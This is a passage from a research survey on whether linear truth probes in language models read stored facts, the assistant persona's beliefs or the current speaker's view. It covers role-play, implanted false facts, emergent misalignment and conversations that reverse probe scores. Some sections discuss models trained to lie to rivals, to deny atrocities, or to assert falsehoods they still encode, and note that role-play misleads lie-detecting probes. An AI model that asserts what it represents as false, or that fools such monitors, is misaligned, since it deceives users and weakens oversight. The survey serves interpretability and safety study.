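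The probe could still have learned something about wording. Every correct answer in the training data matched the reference answer exactly, while the incorrect ones had whatever wording the model produced. The added answers also use the reference wording, so a probe that scored neat, complete names higher would have an advantage. Researchers could test this by adding reference answers from other questions as decoys. A probe that reads the fact should rank the decoys low.

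The probe also misses many correct answers that the model produces. At least one sampled answer was correct for about 44% of the questions, but the probe ranked a correct one first for only 23.7%. The model's most likely answer was correct for 21.2%. Some of the correct samples were probably lucky guesses, which a probe for knowledge would not be expected to rank higher.

Some facts that a model doesn't state can be found in its output probabilities without a probe. In *Are LLMs Really Not Knowledgeable?*, Tao, Wang and colleagues (2024) found that Llama-3-8B's most probable token matched the correct answer for 17.2% of questions, while at least one of its five most probable tokens matched for 57.9%. However, they counted as a match any token that shared three consecutive letters with the answer, so "ton" would match "Boston". More convincingly, Llama-3-70B's accuracy on questions about well-known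 subjects rose from 11.2% to 23.0% when it was prevented from answering "unsure", which the prompt had allowed.

### Better calibration on uncertain answers

Early studies found that probes were often more accurate than a model's answers, and some researchers compared this to lying. *Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper and colleagues, 2023) looked for more ordinary explanations in two very old models, GPT2-XL and GPT-J. In one example, a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.70 when asked whether Sting, the singer of the Police, is a police officer, while a probe favours "no".

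| Questions | GPT2-XL, output | GPT2-XL, probe | GPT-J, output | GPT-J, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ (yes-or-no search queries) | 61.8% | 62.9% | 61.8% | 62.5% |
| SciQ (science exams) | 76.1% | 78.8% | 84.1% | 88.6% |
| CREAK (true and false claims) | 51.1% | 63.5% | 50.4% | 71.0% |

Liu and colleagues sorted disagreements between a model's output and the probe by how confident each was. If a model knew the answer and hid it, the output should be confidently wrong while the probe is confidently right. Such cases were common only on CREAK, where the probe also made many errors. More often, either the output or the probe was unsure. The two also did well on different questions, and combining them raised GPT-J's accuracy on SciQ to 90.5%.

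The probes were also better calibrated. When a well-calibrated probe gives answers a probability of 70%, about 70% of them are right. A probe can be both better calibrated and more accurate than the model's output without being sure of any answer. Suppose a model has only weak evidence about 400 of 1,000 questions, and a bias toward answering "yes" overrides it, so that the model gets 200 of the 400 right. A probe that corrects for the bias might get 240 right, with a confidence of about 60% on each. If it matched the model on the other 600, its total accuracy would be four percentage points higher, even though it would not give strong evidence against the model's answer to any single question.

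The threshold effect that Villuri and colleagues found in Qwen3-0.6B is a recent and much cleaner example. The probe's AUROC for separating valid from invalid conclusions was 0.076 higher than that of the gap between the YES and NO logits. In the versions with 4 and 8 billion parameters, the advantage was only 0.010 and 0.008. Including four worked examples in the prompt raised the smallest model's accuracy from 50% to 82%, mainly because its scores became centered on the threshold while their order stayed much the same.

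The base version of the smallest model already had this preference for YES, so post-training didn't create it. Explaining this bias, at least, doesn't require assuming that a model has learned to hide what it knows because raters prefer something else.

A misplaced threshold can't explain the results of Gekhman and colleagues, however, because K depends only on the order of the scores. A bias toward particular answers could affect K, for instance if "BMW" is more probable than "Volvo Buses" in almost any context. Asking the model to judge each candidate should remove some of this bias, but the probe still did better than those judgments.

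The tasks also differ in that the logical conclusions follow from premises in the prompt, while the maker of a bus has to come from the model's memory. Even on the logic task, the model contains a little information that its output doesn't express. The 4-billion-parameter model got 82 of the 1,200 questions wrong, and a probe trained on other logical structures got 63% of those right.

### Whether training the probe adds knowledge

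A probe learns from thousands of labelled answers, while researchers usually question the model without such training. To make the comparison fairer, Liu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT2-XL on correct question–answer pairs. Its outputs then beat the probe by 6.9 percentage points on SciQ and 4.0 on CREAK, but lost by 1.7 on BoolQ. Fine-tuning the model can therefore remove most of the probe's advantage. It may also have brought out facts that the model already had, so the result doesn't show that the probe got its knowledge from the labels.

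The most basic control is to train and test on different facts. Gekhman and colleagues removed the test questions from the training data. For marriages, they also made sure that nobody named in a training question was the answer to a test question, or vice versa. The probe therefore can't have learned from its labels who makes the B58. But it could have learned general rules for guessing, such as preferring companies whose name shares a word with the product, which favours both Volvo answers.

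Researchers can test how well such rules work by giving a classifier only the text. On the logic task, Villuri and colleagues found that the overlap in wording between premises and conclusion gave an AUROC of 0.76, well below the probe's 0.96. When they removed the premises from the model's input, a new probe still reached 0.82, so some invalid conclusions apparently look wrong by themselves. But when the invalid conclusion only swapped two roles without changing the words, AUROC was 0.59 without the premises and 0.92 with them. In these cases the probe depends on something the model computes from the premises.

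When the same researchers had models write their own conclusions, the probes failed the test. Ten simple features of the visible answer, such as its length and format, predicted correctness better than the activations of the 4-billion-parameter model, with an AUROC of 0.95 compared with 0.82. The models often failed by writing fragments, which are recognisable from the text alone.

Another control uses a different model's activations. Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, trained probes to predict from a question alone whether Qwen, Llama or Gemma would answer it correctly. Some probes used the answering model's activations, and others used those of another model given the same question. If both kinds of probe do equally well, they may only be detecting which questions are hard.

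On the full test sets, a model's own activations usually had no advantage. But two models were both right or both wrong on about 75% to 80% of questions, so whatever predicted one model's success also helped predict the other's. The researchers therefore looked only at questions that one model answered correctly and the other didn't. On these, a model's own activations did better in all nine comparisons for factual questions, by about 5%, but had no advantage for maths.

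This test puts the other model's probe at a disadvantage, because any sign that the other model will succeed is misleading on these questions. The 5% may therefore overstate how much a model's own activations add. But this disadvantage could only arise if activations contain information about what that particular model knows, which is what the test is meant to detect.

In *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, Bhandari, Harshith M R and colleagues (2026) tried to remove cues in the answer by changing the labels. They added the word "True" or "False" after each of a model's answers and trained the probe to predict whether that word was correct.

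| Model's answer | Added word | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | True | Fits |
| Correct | False | Doesn't fit |
| Wrong | True | Doesn't fit |
| Wrong | False | Fits |

With equal numbers of each kind, neither the answer nor the added word alone predicts the label. Small neural networks trained this way on one set of trivia questions reached AUROCs of 0.57 to 0.74 on two other sets, in models with 2 to 3 billion parameters. In five of six comparisons, they transferred better than probes trained on ordinary labels.

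This control is weaker than it seems, because a classifier can still predict the label from the answer and the added word together. Suppose 70% of correct answers are short and 70% of wrong ones are long. A classifier that accepts "True" after short answers and "False" after long ones is right 70% of the time without using any factual information. A neural network can learn this rule from separate features for length and the added word, but a linear probe can't. The best linear probes also transferred, but mostly less well, so it isn't clear how much of the networks' advantage comes from the model's knowledge.

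### Layers that override a right answer

Researchers can also look for unexpressed answers without training a probe. The logit lens takes the activations of an earlier layer and applies the model's own final step, which turns activations into word probabilities. Because this uses no labels, it can't add knowledge the model lacks.

Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023), in *Overthinking the Truth*, used the logit lens on models given misleading examples. The models classified texts, such as financial news, after up to 40 labelled examples. In some prompts, all the labels were wrong in a consistent way. In a toy version of the task, for instance, the examples label vegetables as sports, and the new item is "beet".

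With wrongly labelled examples, the models increasingly gave the wrong label that the examples suggested. But the middle layers of GPT-J did about equally well with right and wrong examples. Accuracy diverged only after about layer 13, rising with right examples and falling with wrong ones. The researchers then switched off the later layers entirely.

| Model | Wrong examples, full model | Wrong examples, late layers off | Right examples, full model | Right examples, late layers off |
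|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 42.0% | 44.6% | 54.2% | 53.7% |
| GPT-J | 37.4% | 47.7% | 65.5% | 64.0% |
| GPT-NeoX | 45.2% | 46.1% | 61.7% | 62.2% |

Each figure has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so among these three models only GPT-J clearly improved. Most of its improvement came from switching off the attention heads. Some late heads attended to the labels of similar examples and copied them. Removing five of these heads, about 1% of the total, reduced the gap in accuracy between prompts with right examples and prompts with wrong ones by 39% on average.

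The middle layers therefore favour the ordinary label, and later layers replace it with the one that the prompt makes probable. This is reasonable for a text predictor, since text that has repeatedly labelled vegetables as sports will probably continue to do so. The switch doesn't show that the model believes the ordinary label and then suppresses it. Halawi and colleagues suggest that the model distinguishes correct examples from incorrect ones only after these middle layers. If so, the earlier layers may favour the right label because the misleading examples haven't yet affected them.

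Later studies suggest that facts often persist to the end of the network, so a late layer can change the answer without erasing the fact. In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, probes recovered the truth perfectly from the final layer of models that always lied to rivals. Villuri and colleagues found that in a logic task, information about validity builds up over the first half of the network and is still present in the output logits. Ashuach and colleagues found that the advantage of a model's own activations on factual questions grows with depth.

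### Right answers that the model rejects

In the studies so far, a probe that read the model's own opinion of an answer would often look like a probe for correctness. Lu separated the two by finding answers that four post-trained models misjudged. The models solved maths problems and named the actors who played film characters, answering each question eight times. When a model gave both right and wrong answers to a question, Lu chose one of each and asked the model whether it believed each answer was correct. Lu kept the pair only if the model gave either "Yes" or "No" a probability of at least 0.7 for both answers. This produced four groups, shown here with the numbers for Qwen2.5-7B on films.

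| Group | Answer | Model's judgement | Number of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Right | Accepts | 769 |
| B | Right | Rejects | 143 |
| C | Wrong | Accepts | 370 |
| D | Wrong | Rejects | 542 |

Lu took the activations at the end of each answer, before the question about its correctness, so the probe couldn't read the model's "Yes" or "No". Let A, B, C and D stand for the average activations of the groups. The direction from D to A is the sum of two parts:

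correctness part = [(A − C) + (B − D)] / 2

self-judgement part = [(A − B) + (C − D)] / 2

Groups B and C are the conflict cases: correctness puts B first, and self-judgement puts C first.

Lu also fitted a difference-of-means direction using only correctness labels. This might seem to avoid the problem, but it doesn't, because models accept right answers more often than wrong ones. In the table, Qwen accepts 84% of the right answers and 41% of the wrong ones. Suppose that being right moves an activation 1 unit along one axis, and being accepted moves it 2 units along another axis at right angles to the first. The direction is then:

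average right answer − average wrong answer = (1, 2 × 0.84) − (0, 2 × 0.41) ≈ (1, 0.87)

A right answer that the model rejects is at (1, 0) and scores 1, while a wrong answer that it accepts is at (0, 2) and scores about 1.75. The direction follows the model's judgement, although nobody used that judgement to fit it.

In Lu's data, this happened in all eight tests where the direction came from one subject and the answers from the other. The table gives the AUROC for ranking accepted wrong answers above rejected right ones. The likelihood columns use only the average log probability of the answer's tokens.

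| Model | Direction from maths, tested on films | Likelihood, films | Direction from films, tested on maths | Likelihood, maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.722 | 0.308 | 0.653 | 0.583 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.794 | 0.355 | 0.567 | 0.513 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.721 | 0.438 | 0.788 | 0.580 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 0.874 | 0.454 | 0.686 | 0.768 |

The film questions are strong evidence against the simplest likelihood explanation, that the directions rank answers by how probable they are. The right answers that the models rejected tended to be more probable than the wrong ones they accepted, but the directions ranked the right answers lower. In maths, likelihood and the models' own judgements agree, and for OLMo likelihood alone ranks the answers more clearly than the direction does.

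Lu therefore also removed the effects of likelihood and answer length from the scores for the two parts of the direction. In all eight tests, the self-judgement part still predicted self-judgement better than the correctness part predicted correctness. For OLMo on maths, the difference between their AUROCs fell from 0.33 to 0.18, so likelihood explained some of that result.

Even the correctness part usually ranked the accepted wrong answers above the right answers, with an AUROC between 0.17 and 0.44 in the eight tests. One possible reason is that a yes-or-no judgement hides differences in confidence. A model may accept both a right and a wrong answer but be surer of the right one. The difference between groups A and C would then partly reflect confidence.

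The directions carry some information about correctness beyond the model's judgement. When Lu compared answers to the same question across all four groups, right answers scored higher than wrong ones even after accounting for the model's judgement, though the judgement had a larger effect in every test. When Lu fitted and tested the correctness part on Llama's maths answers, it ranked right answers above wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.69.

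Lu's directions rank wrong answers highly when the model accepts them, even in a subject the directions weren't fitted on. This is some of the best evidence that truth probes read what the model believes rather than what is true. Few earlier experiments could test whether a probe makes the same mistakes as the model.

But a model's judgement of its answer could reflect how fluent or familiar the answer is, or a commitment to what it has just written, rather than a belief about the question. Lu ruled out one simple alternative, that the directions only predict how likely the model is to say "Yes". On two more sets of questions, the models had to reply with X or Y, and Lu averaged over both ways of assigning the letters. The self-judgement part still transferred better in all 16 tests, though four had too few rejected right answers to be conclusive.

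The results also come from models with at most 14 billion parameters, and only from questions where a model gave both right and wrong answers and judged them confidently. Larger models might separate correctness from their own judgement more clearly. All four models had undergone post-training, so their judgements may partly reflect what raters reward. Repeating the study on base models would help to check this.

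Lu's findings can be reconciled with those of Gekhman and colleagues, whose probe ranks right answers that models never give above wrong ones. A model can fail to produce an answer and still accept it. When asked, Gemma gave the right answer, "Volvo Buses", a 0.980 probability of being correct and a wrong answer, "BMW", 0.941, so it would count as accepting both. A probe that read how strongly Gemma accepts each answer would still rank "Volvo Buses" higher.

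Researchers could check this by asking the models to judge the correct answers that the probe ranked first but the model had never produced, which occurred in 9% of questions. If the models accept most of these answers, the knowledge is missing only from what they generate, and the probe could be reading the models' own judgements of the answers. If they reject many of them, the probe has found facts that the models express neither in their answers nor in their judgements. Researchers would still have to show that the models use these facts, which is one of the standards for calling them beliefs.

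## Role-play, context and whose belief is represented

A language model can write as people who disagree, so it isn't obvious whose beliefs a truth probe would read. A model playing Charles Darwin may defend the luminiferous aether, a substance physicists once thought carried light. The same model rejects the aether when it answers as an ordinary assistant. A truth direction might follow the facts stored in the network regardless of who is speaking, the beliefs of the assistant character the model usually plays, or the beliefs of the speaker in the current text.

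### Dialogue as role-play

*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) argues that a chatbot is always playing a part. Developers can turn a base model into a chatbot by adding a hidden introduction that describes a helpful assistant and gives some sample dialogue. The model then continues the text as such an assistant would. As the conversation continues, it adds to or overrides this description, and the character changes. For example, if a user steers the conversation towards a love triangle, the model may start playing a rejected lover.

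The model doesn't have to settle on one character. Shanahan and colleagues compare this to the game of 20 questions, in which one player thinks of an object and the other tries to guess it. A chatbot answering the questions gives answers that fit its earlier ones, but it doesn't choose an object at the start unless it can write hidden notes. If the user regenerates the final answer, the chatbot may name a different object that fits equally well.

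On this view, the network has no beliefs of its own, and its characters only appear to have them. For example, a model trained before Argentina won the 2022 football World Cup may name France, the 2018 winner, as the current champion. A person who did this would be sincerely mistaken, but Shanahan and colleagues describe the model as playing a knowledgeable person from 2018. But to play that person well, the model needs to have stored the fact that France won in 2018. A truth probe could read that fact whether or not anyone calls it a belief.

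### The Assistant as a character

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) apply a similar idea to post-trained models in *The Persona Selection Model*. They propose that pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters, and that post-training refines one of them, which they call the Assistant. Their proposal is broader than Joshi and colleagues' persona hypothesis, which concerns only how truthful different groups of authors are.

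Marks, Lindsey and Olah hesitate to attribute beliefs to the network but think it makes sense to attribute them to its characters, as readers do with characters in a novel. In one example, a base model continues a story about Linda, who asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job. Linda doesn't know that David wants the job himself. The model has to keep track of both what David is doing and what Linda thinks he is doing to write the next sentence well.

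They also distinguish a character's mistakes from the author's. If a character claims that water boils at 50°C, the author may want the character to be wrong or may not know the right temperature. The network would contain the correct fact only in the first case.

Suppose further training has taught a model's Assistant that cakes bake best at 450°F. The network still contains the usual temperature, 350°F, and uses it when writing as a baker. If all the speakers are sincere, the three kinds of probe should give these scores.

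| Statement | Probe for stored facts | Probe for the Assistant's beliefs | Probe for the speaker's beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darwin: "The aether transmits light." | Low | Low | High |
| The Assistant: "Cakes bake best at 450°F." | Low | High | High |
| A baker in a story: "Cakes bake best at 350°F." | High | Low | High |

Marks and colleagues cite evidence that post-training mostly reuses what a model learned in pretraining. For instance, the direction that separates the Assistant from other characters also exists in base models, where it appears to represent helpful, professional people. Du and colleagues' finding that truth directions barely change in post-training is consistent with this. But their finding doesn't show which column of the table is right, because all three give the same answer for simple statements about cities.

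### Falsehoods that Darwin would have accepted

*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* tests the first row of the table. The researchers had models play ten historical figures, including Darwin, Marie Curie and Thucydides, and five invented types, such as an Athenian chronicler. For each character, they collected 120 falsehoods that the character would probably have accepted, such as the claim about the aether, and 120 that the character would have rejected, such as made-up claims about subjects the character knew well. A probe for stored facts should score both groups low, since all the statements are false today, but a probe for the speaker's beliefs should score the accepted ones higher.

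The models adopted the characters easily. When given a prompt describing the character, Llama 3.3 70B stayed in character every time it was asked about its name, birthplace and era. After fine-tuning on 300 answers written in the character's voice, it stayed in character in 98.4% of its answers.

Raw probe scores aren't comparable between models, so the researchers put them on a common scale:

scaled score = (score − average score of false statements) / (average score of true statements − average score of false statements)

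An average false statement therefore scores 0 and an average true one scores 1. If false statements average −6 and true ones average 4, a statement with a raw score of −2 has a scaled score of 0.4. For fine-tuned models, the researchers trained a new probe on each model and reset the scale. They then measured how much the scaled score of a falsehood rose compared with the original model.

After fine-tuning on a persona, the probe's average score for falsehoods that the character would have accepted rose by only 0.05, to 0.43. True statements that the character would also have accepted averaged 0.86. The model spoke as Darwin, but the probe still placed Darwin's mistakes nearer to the false statements than to the true ones. This suggests that the probe reads stored facts or the Assistant's beliefs rather than the speaker's beliefs.

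Role-play still had some effect. On the raw scale, scores for falsehoods the character accepts rose relative to scores for those it rejects, by 0.86 with a prompt and by 0.93 after fine-tuning, and the difference had the same sign for all 15 characters. The probe may therefore pick up a little of what the speaker accepts.

A separate probe distinguished accepted falsehoods from rejected ones with 95.2% accuracy, and its direction was almost at right angles to the truth direction. This suggests that the activations encode what a character would accept separately from what is true. But the probe may only be distinguishing old scientific theories from made-up claims, which doesn't require information about the character.

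### Character training and emergent misalignment

The researchers also tried a more intensive method called Open Character Training. They wrote a short description of each character's voice and worldview, trained the model to prefer answers that fit the description, and then fine-tuned the model on self-descriptions it had written in character.

For comparison, they created models with emergent misalignment by training them to give bad medical advice. Emergent misalignment is when training a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly in unrelated situations. After this training, 6% of Llama's sampled answers to open-ended questions were harmful, up from 0%.

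Marks and colleagues explain emergent misalignment by asking what sort of person would behave as the Assistant does in the training examples. Someone who secretly puts security flaws in other people's code is probably malicious or careless, so training on such code makes the Assistant more like that sort of person. Training on the same code doesn't make the model broadly misaligned if the user in the examples asks for insecure code.

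To measure commitment, the researchers made each model assert a falsehood and then challenged it with "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." They also asked questions whose answers depended on the falsehood. The table gives the results for Llama 3.3 70B.

| Training | Rise in scaled score | Claims defended | Later answers that fit the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on a persona | 0.05 | 14.2% | 34.5% |
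| Character training | 0.124 | 62.3% | 70.1% |
| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The first two rows cover falsehoods the character would have accepted. In the last row, the rise of 0.28 is for claims that deny historical atrocities or praise the people responsible for them, the kind of claim whose scores rose most. The other two figures in that row also cover eleven other kinds of claim, including simple factual errors, so they don't measure how often the model defended the atrocity claims alone.

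The figure for character training is less certain than it looks. It comes from layer 30, where the original probe, trained on plain text, did no better than chance on statements in a chat format. At layer 56, where that probe worked, the scores of accepted falsehoods rose by 0.201 relative to rejected ones. The increase was 0.04 when the researchers used the original model's probe and scale, and 0.39 when they kept the original probe but set the scale again. All three figures are positive, but they hardly establish how much the model's view of the world had changed.

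The result for emergent misalignment is more robust. With the original model's probe and scale, scores for atrocity denial rose by 0.48 instead of 0.29, so training on medical advice had changed how the probe scored statements about the Holocaust. If the training only made the Assistant more malicious, as Marks, Lindsey and Olah's account suggests, the probe's scores must depend partly on the Assistant's character. The training could also have changed the stored facts. Researchers could check this by having the misaligned model write as a careful historian and seeing whether the scores fall again. The probe might also partly measure how likely the text is, since a malicious speaker is more likely to deny atrocities.

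Behaviour and probe scores agree most closely for the models fine-tuned on a persona. Those models defended about 7% of claims whose probe scores were one standard deviation below average, and 27% of claims whose scores were one standard deviation above. They often withdrew a claim while staying in character, so dropping the persona doesn't explain those withdrawals.

In other cases, probe scores don't match how often models defend claims when challenged. Character training made models defend falsehoods about as often as emergent misalignment did, but it changed probe scores less. The misaligned models also often defended simple errors, such as "Paris is the capital city of Germany", although the scores of such statements rose by only 0.01. The researchers conclude that the challenge partly measures a general reluctance to back down, so a model that defends a claim doesn't necessarily represent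 it as true.

### How deeply models hold implanted facts

The challenge and the follow-up questions come from *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025), which examines whether models really believe false facts that researchers implant in them. It measures what it calls belief depth by how much the belief affects the model's work on related tasks, how well it survives criticism, and how closely it resembles ordinary knowledge in the model's activations.

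The claim about baking cakes at 450°F is one of 24 false facts the researchers implanted in Llama 3.3 70B. To see whether the model used it, they asked for smart oven code, safety rules for a commercial bakery and an estimate of a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on baking temperature because hotter ovens wear out sooner. To see whether the belief survived criticism, they told the model that its training had included something false, asked it to find the error in a text, or had another model argue against the claim for four turns.

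The researchers compared three ways of implanting a fact in a model: giving it a persuasive system prompt, editing its weights directly, and fine-tuning it. Direct editing performed poorly. For fine-tuning, they mixed 40,000 invented documents that took the fact for granted, such as news articles and textbooks, with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

Prompted models used the false fact in related tasks but often abandoned it when challenged. Models trained on documents usually kept it, and sometimes tried to persuade their opponent. Letting a reasoning model think longer made almost no difference. The main exceptions were claims that contradict basic knowledge. A model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used the law in physics problems, but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it.

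A standard truth probe didn't distinguish these shallow beliefs from deep ones. Whether a claim was implanted by prompting or by training on documents, the probe usually classified it as true and the original fact as false, except for the most absurd claims. For a prompted model, the probe's classification therefore matched the model's current answer but didn't predict whether that answer would change when the model was challenged.

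Slocum and colleagues then looked for a direction that reveals the false facts. They implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in a smaller Llama model, added 20 subjects with no implanted facts, and trained each probe on all but one subject. The probes detected most of the false facts. They missed all those about events after the model's original training data ended, and three of the five about plausible earlier events, such as a golfer's decision not to change tours.

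This suggests that a model can represent an implanted fact much like a true one and still keep information that distinguishes the two. It doesn't prove that the model disbelieved the facts that the probes detected, because the invented documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do, and the probes may have picked up a trace of this.

The persona study found that prompts hardly made accepted falsehoods look true to a probe, while Slocum and colleagues found that prompts could reverse a probe's classification. This may be because Slocum and colleagues' prompts argued for the very claim they tested, while a prompt to play Darwin needn't mention the aether. Researchers could test this by giving a model playing Darwin a lecture on the aether and then scoring the claim again. The position of the statement probably doesn't explain the difference. The persona researchers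 put statements in the user's message, but they got similar results when they put them in the assistant's, as Slocum and colleagues did.

### How earlier sentences change a score

*Truth-value judgment in language models* (Schouten, Bloem and colleagues, 2024) directly measures how a statement's probe score depends on the sentences before it. One example asks whether New York has its shortest period of daylight in December or June. The prompt first states that New York is in the northern hemisphere and that December falls in winter there, then gives an answer. These premises support "December" and contradict "June".

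The table gives average logistic regression scores for Llama-2-7B on such science questions. The last two columns compare the size of the change caused by an irrelevant premise with the size of the change caused by the relevant one. A value of 1 means the two changes are equally large.

| Probe training | Answer alone | After supporting premises | After contradicting premises | Effect of random characters | Effect of unrelated premises |
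|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers without premises | 0.50 | 0.78 | 0.24 | 1.04 | 0.90 |
| Answers with premises | 0.50 | 0.92 | 0.10 | 0.52 | 0.58 |

The probes reasonably respond to relevant premises, even the one trained without premises. But they also respond to random characters, which shouldn't affect how they score a claim about daylight in New York. These two columns don't show the direction of the changes, however. Relevant premises mostly moved scores the right way, while irrelevant ones may have raised some scores and lowered others.

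Schouten and colleagues also labelled the premises "incorrect". If the model relied only on the text, it would accept this label, and supporting premises shouldn't raise the answer's score above 0.50. If it relied only on its own knowledge of New York, the label shouldn't matter, and the score should stay at 0.78. The probe in the first row averaged 0.59, so the model seems to use both. In the later layers of another model, OLMo-7B, instruction tuning increased reliance on the text.

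The direction also appears to affect the model's inferences. The researchers steered the activations of true premises towards falsehood in Llama-2-13B, then measured the score of the answer that followed. Answers that the premises supported scored lower, by up to about ten percentage points, and answers that they contradicted scored higher. Marks and Tegmark had shown that steering a statement changes the model's true-or-false answer about that statement. Here, steering one statement also affects another that is related to it in meaning, which is closer to how a belief should behave.

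### Conversations that reverse a probe

A whole conversation can have a stronger effect than a premise. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, trained probes on Gemma 3 27B to tell right from wrong answers to yes-or-no questions. They told the model that it was "opposite day" and that it should answer every question wrongly. After a few examples, the probe scored wrong answers above right ones. They suspected the probe had learned which answer suited the situation, so they added opposite-day examples to its training data and used the retrained probe from then on.

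The researchers then had the model process a scripted conversation in which it praises the spiritual power of chakras and eventually describes itself as a god. The probe still worked on general questions, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum, but on questions about chakras it began scoring the false answers higher than the true ones. The model's own answers changed in the same way.

| Questions | Correct answers, no conversation | Correct answers, after the conversation |
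|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 95.0% |
| Chakras | 77.8% | 0% |

A conversation about whether the model was conscious had a similar effect, although the right answers to those questions are more debatable. It made little difference whether Gemma had written its side of the conversation or the researchers had copied it from another model. Gemma 3 12B showed somewhat weaker changes, and Gemma 3 4B showed few.

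In the most revealing test, two copies of a model argued in a scripted debate about whether they were conscious. The scores swung back and forth as the model switched sides. Lampinen and colleagues interpret the swings as role-play rather than changes in belief, since people don't usually change their minds every time they switch sides in a debate exercise. The scores hardly moved after the model wrote a story about a civilisation inside the sun, so the direction seems to follow the position the model is currently speaking for rather than whatever the text contains.

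The probe read activations at the word "Yes" or "No" in the model's reply, where a direction for truth is hard to tell apart from a direction for the reply that fits the conversation. The opposite-day examples rule out a probe that always follows the expected reply, but not one that follows it only when the conversation has built up a character. The experiment also doesn't show that the model used this direction to choose its answers.

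### Layers, tasks and a request to judge

Even without a character or a conversation, the truth direction researchers find depends on how they look for it. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* trains probes at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. A probe trained on plain statements about cities was almost perfect from layer 4 onwards, but between layers 4 and 10 it got negated statements almost exactly backwards. It handled them well only from the middle layers on. This matches the change Marks and Tegmark saw across the layers of LLaMA-2-13B.

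Task difficulty also limits probes. One dataset asked whether exactly two of five listed cities were in a given country. A probe trained on this task reached an AUROC of 0.82, but one trained on the same task with only two cities reached 0.57. The model can check each fact separately when there are two cities, but it has to count when there are five. Truth directions for arithmetic also emerged in later layers than those for simple facts. A statement can therefore get an uninformative score because the model hasn't yet worked out the answer, or because it represents the result differently.

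The researchers then put the question "Is the following correct?" before each statement. For simple facts, the best direction with the question was almost at right angles to the best direction without it. Different wordings of the question produced similar directions. The question also helped some probes transfer to other tasks. A probe trained on sums with two operations transferred only weakly to facts about cities when the question was absent, but reached 0.96 when it was included.

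One interpretation is that a bare statement leads the model to represent what the text asserts, while the question leads it to prepare the Assistant's verdict. If so, the two directions represent different things, and a probe trained on bare statements may not read the Assistant's opinion. The experiment doesn't establish this interpretation, because it didn't compare the probes' outputs with the models' answers.

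### Whether a belief can depend on context

Human judgements depend on context too. A reader of Sherlock Holmes accepts that Holmes lives in Baker Street within the story, but doesn't believe that he is real. Someone can also suppose that a coin is biased, work out what would follow, and still believe it is fair. In Chalmers's terms, supposing and believing are different attitudes to the same proposition. A probe whose score changes with the text might therefore be reading an attitude other than belief, while the belief stays the same.

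Let H be a conclusion and Q a premise. Someone who supposes Q reports P(H | Q), the probability of H given Q, without changing P(H), while someone who learns Q replaces P(H) with P(H | Q). A probe that responds to Q could be reading either a supposition or a new belief, and its score alone doesn't show which. Schouten and colleagues found no layer at which a probe was accurate but ignored the premises, so these probes never read P(H) by itself.

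What happens afterwards is more informative, because a supposition should end when the exercise does, while a new belief should last and affect unrelated tasks. By this standard, the prompted facts in Slocum and colleagues' study look like suppositions, because the models used them but dropped them under pressure. Most of the facts implanted with documents look more like beliefs. The chakra conversation falls in between, because the scores moved back only partly when Lampinen and colleagues added an exchange in which the model criticises its earlier claims.

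Context sensitivity alone is therefore a weak objection to the belief reading. The response to random characters is a stronger objection, because neither supposing nor learning would explain it. The swings during the debate are also a problem for using probes to detect lies. If the direction follows whichever side the model is arguing, it will score a false statement as true when the model is playing someone who believes it. Role-played characters misled many probes in a similar way in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*.

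A model may still represent the facts and the speaker's view at the same time. Schouten and colleagues describe a study by Wentao Zhu and colleagues in which linear probes accurately read from short stories both whether a statement was true and whether the main character believed it. The stories included characters with mistaken beliefs, which the training data for most truth probes lack.

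## Models trained to say what is false

A prompt changes a model's answers for one conversation, but training can make it give the same false answer every time. Suppose developers train a model to answer "green" whenever someone asks the colour of the sky. The model may still encode that the sky is blue, or it may come to believe that the sky is green. It may also learn a reflex, in which the question triggers the word "green" without any internal representation that the answer is false. The answer is the same in all three cases, but a probe that reads belief should give different results.

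| What training produced | Belief probe on the model's answer, "green" | Paint the model picks to match a clear sky |
|---|---|---|
| A model that still encodes the fact | Low | Blue |
| A model that believes the falsehood | High | Green |
| A reflex | No consistent score | Probably blue |

A model that gives a false answer by reflex may still store the fact, because training on one question puts little pressure on it to erase a fact it uses elsewhere. A probe might then score "The sky is blue" highly in another context, but this wouldn't show that the model represented its own answer as false while giving it. Some trained falsehoods require more than a reflex. In the ally-and-rival experiment, a model that always lied to rivals had to use the secret bit to give the opposite answer.

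### Whether the original fact survives

*Knowingly Wrong* (2026) measures how much of a true fact remains after a model has learned to deny it. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen 3.6-27B on false versions of various facts, one fact at a time, and used a linear truth probe to score new statements about each fact:

surviving belief = score of the true version − score of the false version

Every fine-tuned model asserted the false claim it was trained on when asked, but how much of the model's original belief survived training varied from claim to claim. Models that kept more of their original belief also tended to be more misaligned.

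This supports the belief reading, because a probe that only followed the model's most probable answer should have favoured the false version in every model. The result also fits the persona account of Marks, Lindsey and Olah. A person who is merely mistaken isn't dishonest, so training should make the Assistant more like a dishonest person only when it teaches the Assistant to assert what it knows to be false. But this is a correlation across facts, and the facts that survive training may differ in other ways, such as being better known, that could also affect misalignment.

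Training on documents written as if a falsehood were true seems more likely to change the belief itself. Models that Slocum and colleagues trained this way usually defended the implanted facts. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) adds evidence from activations, using a readout that rises when a model treats a statement as false. In the original model, the readout averaged 0.534 for false facts and 0.007 for true ones. After fine-tuning on documents about one false fact, it was 0.006 for that fact but still 0.324 for false facts that the researchers had implanted in other models.

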